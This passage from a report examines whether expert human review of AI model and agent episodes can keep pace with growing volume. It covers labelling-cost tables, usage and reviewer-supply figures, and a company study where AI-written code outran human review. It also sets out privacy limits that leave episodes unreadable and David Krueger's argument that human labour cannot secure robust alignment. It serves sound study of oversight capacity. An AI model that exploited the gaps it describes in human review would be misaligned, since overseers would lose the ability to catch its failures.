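Whether expert review can keep pace at larger volumes depends mostly on f. In the earlier cost model, the number of labels that minimizes cost grows as √N or N^(2/3), depending on how fast the policy learns. The table starts from the same 10,000 labels a day and again assumes that one rater spends 45 minutes on each label.

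| Episodes a day | f stays at 0.1% | Labels grow as N^(2/3) | Labels grow as √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 100 million | 12,500 | 5,800 | 3,950 |
| 1 billion | 125,000 | 26,900 | 12,500 |
| 10 billion | 1.25 million | 125,000 | 39,500 |

At 10 billion episodes, the slowest growth in the number of labelled episodes requires about 3% as many reviewers as labelling a fixed fraction does. The fraction stays fixed if new kinds of task appear in proportion to the increase in volume.

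### How much there is to review

Volume figures come from the companies themselves, sometimes through the press, and most are counts of people rather than episodes. Sam Altman said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) claimed more than 800 million. Google claims a billion users for Gemini and Meta more than a billion for its assistant, but TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that those companies count monthly users, so their figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

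The number of episodes probably grows faster than the number of users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the longer people have ChatGPT, the more often they use it and the broader the range of tasks they use it for. More frequent use raises N, and a broader range of tasks slows the fall in f.

If each of the 1.2 billion users has five conversations a week, that makes about 860 million conversations a day. Labelling 0.1% of them at ten minutes each would take about 24,000 people. For images, OpenAI gives a direct count. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) relays an interview in which Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said ChatGPT makes 1.5 billion images a week. Checking 0.1% of them at one minute each would take about 600 people.

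OpenAI's 2025 figure for software that uses its models directly was 6 billion tokens a minute. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. At 250 words a minute, reading all of it would take 72 million people working six hours a day, so full review was already infeasible then.

Agent runs are harder to count. Altman wrote in February 2026 that weekly users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had more than tripled since the start of the year (LatestLY, *OpenAI Codex Users More Than Tripled Since Beginning of 2026*, 2026). He did not say how many runs they made, so the figure of 10 million runs in the worked example is an assumption.

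Runs vary in length as much as in number. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median length was 33 steps for one group of agents and 9 for another, and the run with the renamed account had 201 logged events in 22 minutes. Wang and colleagues also note that repeated failures can stretch a task from twenty operations to eighty, so bad episodes may take longer to review than good ones.

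Agents are also taking on longer tasks. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR, a research organisation that makes these measurements, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). GDPval's experts took about a quarter as long to grade a task as a person takes to do it. If that ratio holds and customers hand over tasks as long as the agents can manage, doubling every seven months more than triples m in a year, even if N doesn't grow.

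### How many experts are for sale

Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals to train and test AI models, provides the clearest evidence of the supply of expert reviewers. In February 2026 it was paying more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 contractors, some of whom earned up to $100 an hour, according to a Business Insider report relayed by Минфин's *Стартап Mercor платит более $1 млн в день экспертам в различных областях* (2026). That averages about $50 per contractor per day, or roughly one hour's work at $47 an hour. The total is equivalent to about 5,300 people working full-time at six hours a day.

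Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and it pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. The Information took these figures from a financial document, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises its report. Contractors therefore received about $2.3 million a day, enough for 8,000 people at the same pay and hours, or fewer than 4,000 if the average hourly rate was nearer $100.

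So one supplier could have staffed the 1,250-person team several times over, but not the team of 12,500. It was also serving many customers, and its contractors do work besides reviewing episodes. Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell similar services, so total supply is larger. Mercor claims more than five million experts in its network, and TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* repeats that figure. If both numbers are right, well under 1% of the network was being paid in February, and nobody knows how many of the others would accept work at current rates.

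Money looks like the smaller obstacle for the largest laboratories. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day, according to its filing for a stock-market listing (reported in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). The 1,250 reviewers would cost 0.7% as much, and the 12,500 about 7%. AI model companies accounted for about 91% of Mercor's revenue, so together they paid it roughly $560 million in that half-year, a sixteenth of what Anthropic alone spent on computing.

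The laboratories may soon face more competition for the same experts. Mercor expects AI model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with the rest coming from start-ups and large firms in other industries. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), who stands to profit if he is right, predicts in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that every job will need its own agents and that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve.

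### What happens when output outruns review

Software companies have already faced this problem, because AI writes code faster than colleagues can check it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a one-year target of doubling the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The company reached the target in the tenth month, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

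| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that drew a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The load on each reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Relative to the growth in volume, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

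The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage, since developers don't reverse changes for defects that nobody has noticed yet. The company was an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

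The company let f in the formula fall without deciding how low it should go. When reviewers approve changes without comment, the approval is also the only training data they provide. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how deeply, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review.

Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,100 open-source repositories for AI research and development. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among "fleet operators", a group with stronger signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30%. AI code may also take more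 effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review. He et al. found no extra rounds, but about 20% more time between the first human review and completion.

Outside software, many companies avoid the problem by limiting how much their agents do without a person. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in use or on trial. In 68% of these systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The study's best-known figure, that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation, comes from a question that only 31 respondents answered and that let them choose several methods. It means that about 23 teams listed human checking among their methods. About half listed AI judges.

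Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams. Those that used an AI judge sent experts its low-confidence cases and a random share of its confident ones, which amounts to routing with a random floor. Fourteen of the 20 teams didn't retrain their models. They found that retraining takes a lot of work and has to be repeated whenever the underlying model changes. These teams use labels to improve their prompts, so this report's training calculations apply only to the minority that do retrain.

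### Episodes that nobody may read

Privacy objections limited human review of voice assistant recordings. In 2019 Google said that its language experts listened to about 0.2% of Assistant recordings, and Apple said that people heard less than 1% of daily Siri requests. The companies could easily staff review of such small shares. But most users didn't know that anyone listened, some recordings had started by accident, and contractors told journalists that they heard medical details and intimate conversations. Both companies suspended the practice and later asked users to opt in. Amazon, whose workers listened to Alexa recordings, let users opt out.

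Business contracts keep other episodes out of retraining. Pan and colleagues found that 69% of the deployed agents they asked about retrieve confidential data. One team that handles medical records has an agreement forbidding its model provider to train on them. An agent's logs may also be scattered. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank that uses agents to check new clients, where several companies hold the logs and don't share them.

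Providers have a commercial reason to promise not to look at customers' content. In September 2026 OpenAI announced Private Intelligence, a service that runs safety checks without storing that content, according to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). Automatic checks like these can flag episodes, but if no reviewer can read the episodes afterwards, nobody can learn how often the checks are wrong on that traffic.

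These limits hardly reduce the number of labels a company can collect. If only 10% of users opt in, a company with 10 million episodes a day still has a million to choose from, a hundred times what it plans to label. But the open episodes may differ from the closed ones. Suppose 40% of episodes are closed, and reviewers find that 1% of the open ones fail. If 3% of the closed ones fail, the true rate is 1.8%, and labelling more open episodes would not reveal it. Weighting by 1/p can't help, because p is zero for every closed episode. The company can prove only that the overall rate lies between 0.6% and 40.6%.

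The provider can narrow that range by asking clients for help. A client's staff could label a random sample and send back only the counts, or the provider could offer a discount in return for reviewing one random episode in 1,000. Either would bring the closed traffic into the estimate, though a client that suspects its episodes are embarrassing might refuse.

### Skills that few people have

The formula treats reviewers as interchangeable. A company with 1,250 reviewers may still have nobody who can judge a Portuguese tax return or a change to the control software of a power station, and raising pay won't produce such a person before the next retraining. Srikumar and Nguyen make the same point about the bank, where a reviewer has to know the field to decide whether an agent rejected a client for a defensible reason or a discriminatory one. They also warn that in network security, 71% of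 analysts in monitoring centres report burnout and routinely miss real alerts among the false ones.

AI could also shrink the supply of expert reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues review evidence that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the judgement that reviewing requires, because they skip the practice that builds it. An occupation that hands most of its work to agents would then have fewer experienced reviewers after a generation. The evidence so far comes from studies of reasoning and learning, and nobody has measured the effect on the number of reviewers.

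### The argument that labour will run short

In *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger writes that all the human labour available will not, he thinks, be enough for *robust* alignment. He expects developers to need methods that learn more from each label, and probably different kinds of model. According to him, the prevailing view among alignment researchers is that nobody needs to worry about how many labels training takes. On that view, developers could in the limit "just pay everyone to provide feedback", and in practice a few thousand examples seem good enough.

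Krueger gives no calculation, but the word "robust" matters. A few thousand labels can make a model good on average, but showing that it almost never fails badly requires labelling a fraction of episodes that doesn't fall with volume. By the rule of three, a company that wants to rule out more than 100 severe failures a day has to label 3% of its episodes. At 10 million episodes a day and 45 minutes per label, that takes 37,500 reviewers. At a billion episodes a day, it takes 3.75 million, three quarters of the network Mercor claims, all working full time at a cost of about $1 billion a day. In this case Krueger's conclusion follows from the arithmetic, unless the company can prevent severe failures without relying on sampling.

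Krueger also doubts the usual remedy of giving reviewers AI assistants. A developer who relies on a safe assistant to help show that a system is safe must also show that the assistant is safe, and he doesn't think anyone has built that first safe assistant. He would rather aim for AI systems that do simpler tasks, which people feel competent to judge unaided. He thinks AI assistance might still make systems more reliable on those tasks, for example if developers collected both unaided and AI-assisted judgements and deployed a system only when it was judged safe both ways, though this would double part of the labelling work.

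Readers who replied to Krueger's post objected more to the proposal than to the arithmetic. One argued that getting more from each label itself makes AI more capable, so it carries the risk that Krueger wants to avoid. Another expected commercial researchers to work on supervision beyond human ability as soon as it became tractable, because their models would need it. If so, the shortage of labour will lead them to develop a remedy, though it might improve products without making them safer.

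### The argument that review can keep up

The optimistic case is that three things shrink the workload together. The cheapest labelled fraction falls as volume grows, training methods get more out of each label, and AI help makes each label quicker. In the cost model with the faster learning curve, total reviewing time is proportional to

√(N × A × m),

where A is again the amount the policy has to learn. A tenfold change in any of the three therefore changes the workload only about threefold.

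Suppose volume grows a hundredfold, from 10 million to a billion episodes. Suppose also that better training divides A by ten, the saving that Asghari and colleagues measured with simulated labellers, and that AI help cuts the time per label from 45 minutes to 27, in line with the best result reported earlier. The company then needs about 3,100 reviewers, up from 1,250. If each label takes three hours instead, because the tasks have become longer, it needs about 7,900. Both numbers are within what Mercor alone was probably supplying in mid-2026.

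Some of the work may not need people. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds simulated software environments where an agent learns from whether it completed a task. Some researchers expect these environments to replace human feedback in places. They suit work with a checkable result, such as code that has to pass tests, but Pan and colleagues found that most deployed agents have no such check. An AI agent that handles insurance, for example, may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval comes late.

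Reviewing work also takes less time than doing it, which limits the demand for experts. If agents produced as much as an entire profession, and experts checked 0.1% of that output in a quarter of the time they would have needed to produce it, the checking would occupy about 0.025% of the profession. If agents produced a hundred times as much, it would occupy 2.5%, or 25% with ten raters on each piece. Most occupations could spare 2.5% of their people. This estimate applies only to work that the profession already does, and it assumes that checking 0.1% is enough.

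The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. The optimistic arithmetic is about average quality on familiar work with a clear standard, while Krueger's position is about failures that are rare, severe or beyond an unaided person's judgement. The approvals, caps and removed permissions described earlier reduce the need to sample for severe failures, but approvals also take reviewers' time, because reviewers must check every action that needs approval.

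### Figures that would decide it

| Figure | Review keeps pace if | Review falls behind if |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed to hold the failure rate steady as volume grows | They grow no faster than √N | They grow in step with N, because new tasks keep arriving |
| Minutes per label, at equal accuracy | AI help offsets longer tasks | They rise with the length of the tasks |
| Severe failures tolerable in a day | Caps and approvals keep them rare without sampling | Sampling is the only protection |
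| Share of episodes closed to review | It is small, or a consenting sample fails at the same rate | It is large and nobody can check it |
| Pay for a reviewer with fixed qualifications | It stays level while the hours sold increase | It climbs and positions stay empty |

A company can measure the first two from its own records by noting, over a few retraining rounds, how many labels each round used, how long they took and what the random floor showed afterwards. Using only routine logs of this kind, He and colleagues found that review had thinned at a company whose own target metric showed nothing wrong.

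Outside observers are most likely to get early warning of a shortage of expert reviewers from changes in hourly pay. Mercor's revenue growth can't show whether there is a shortage, because revenue would rise both if experts were plentiful and if they were scarce and expensive. Hourly rates and hours sold for the same specialism, published each year, would distinguish the two cases.
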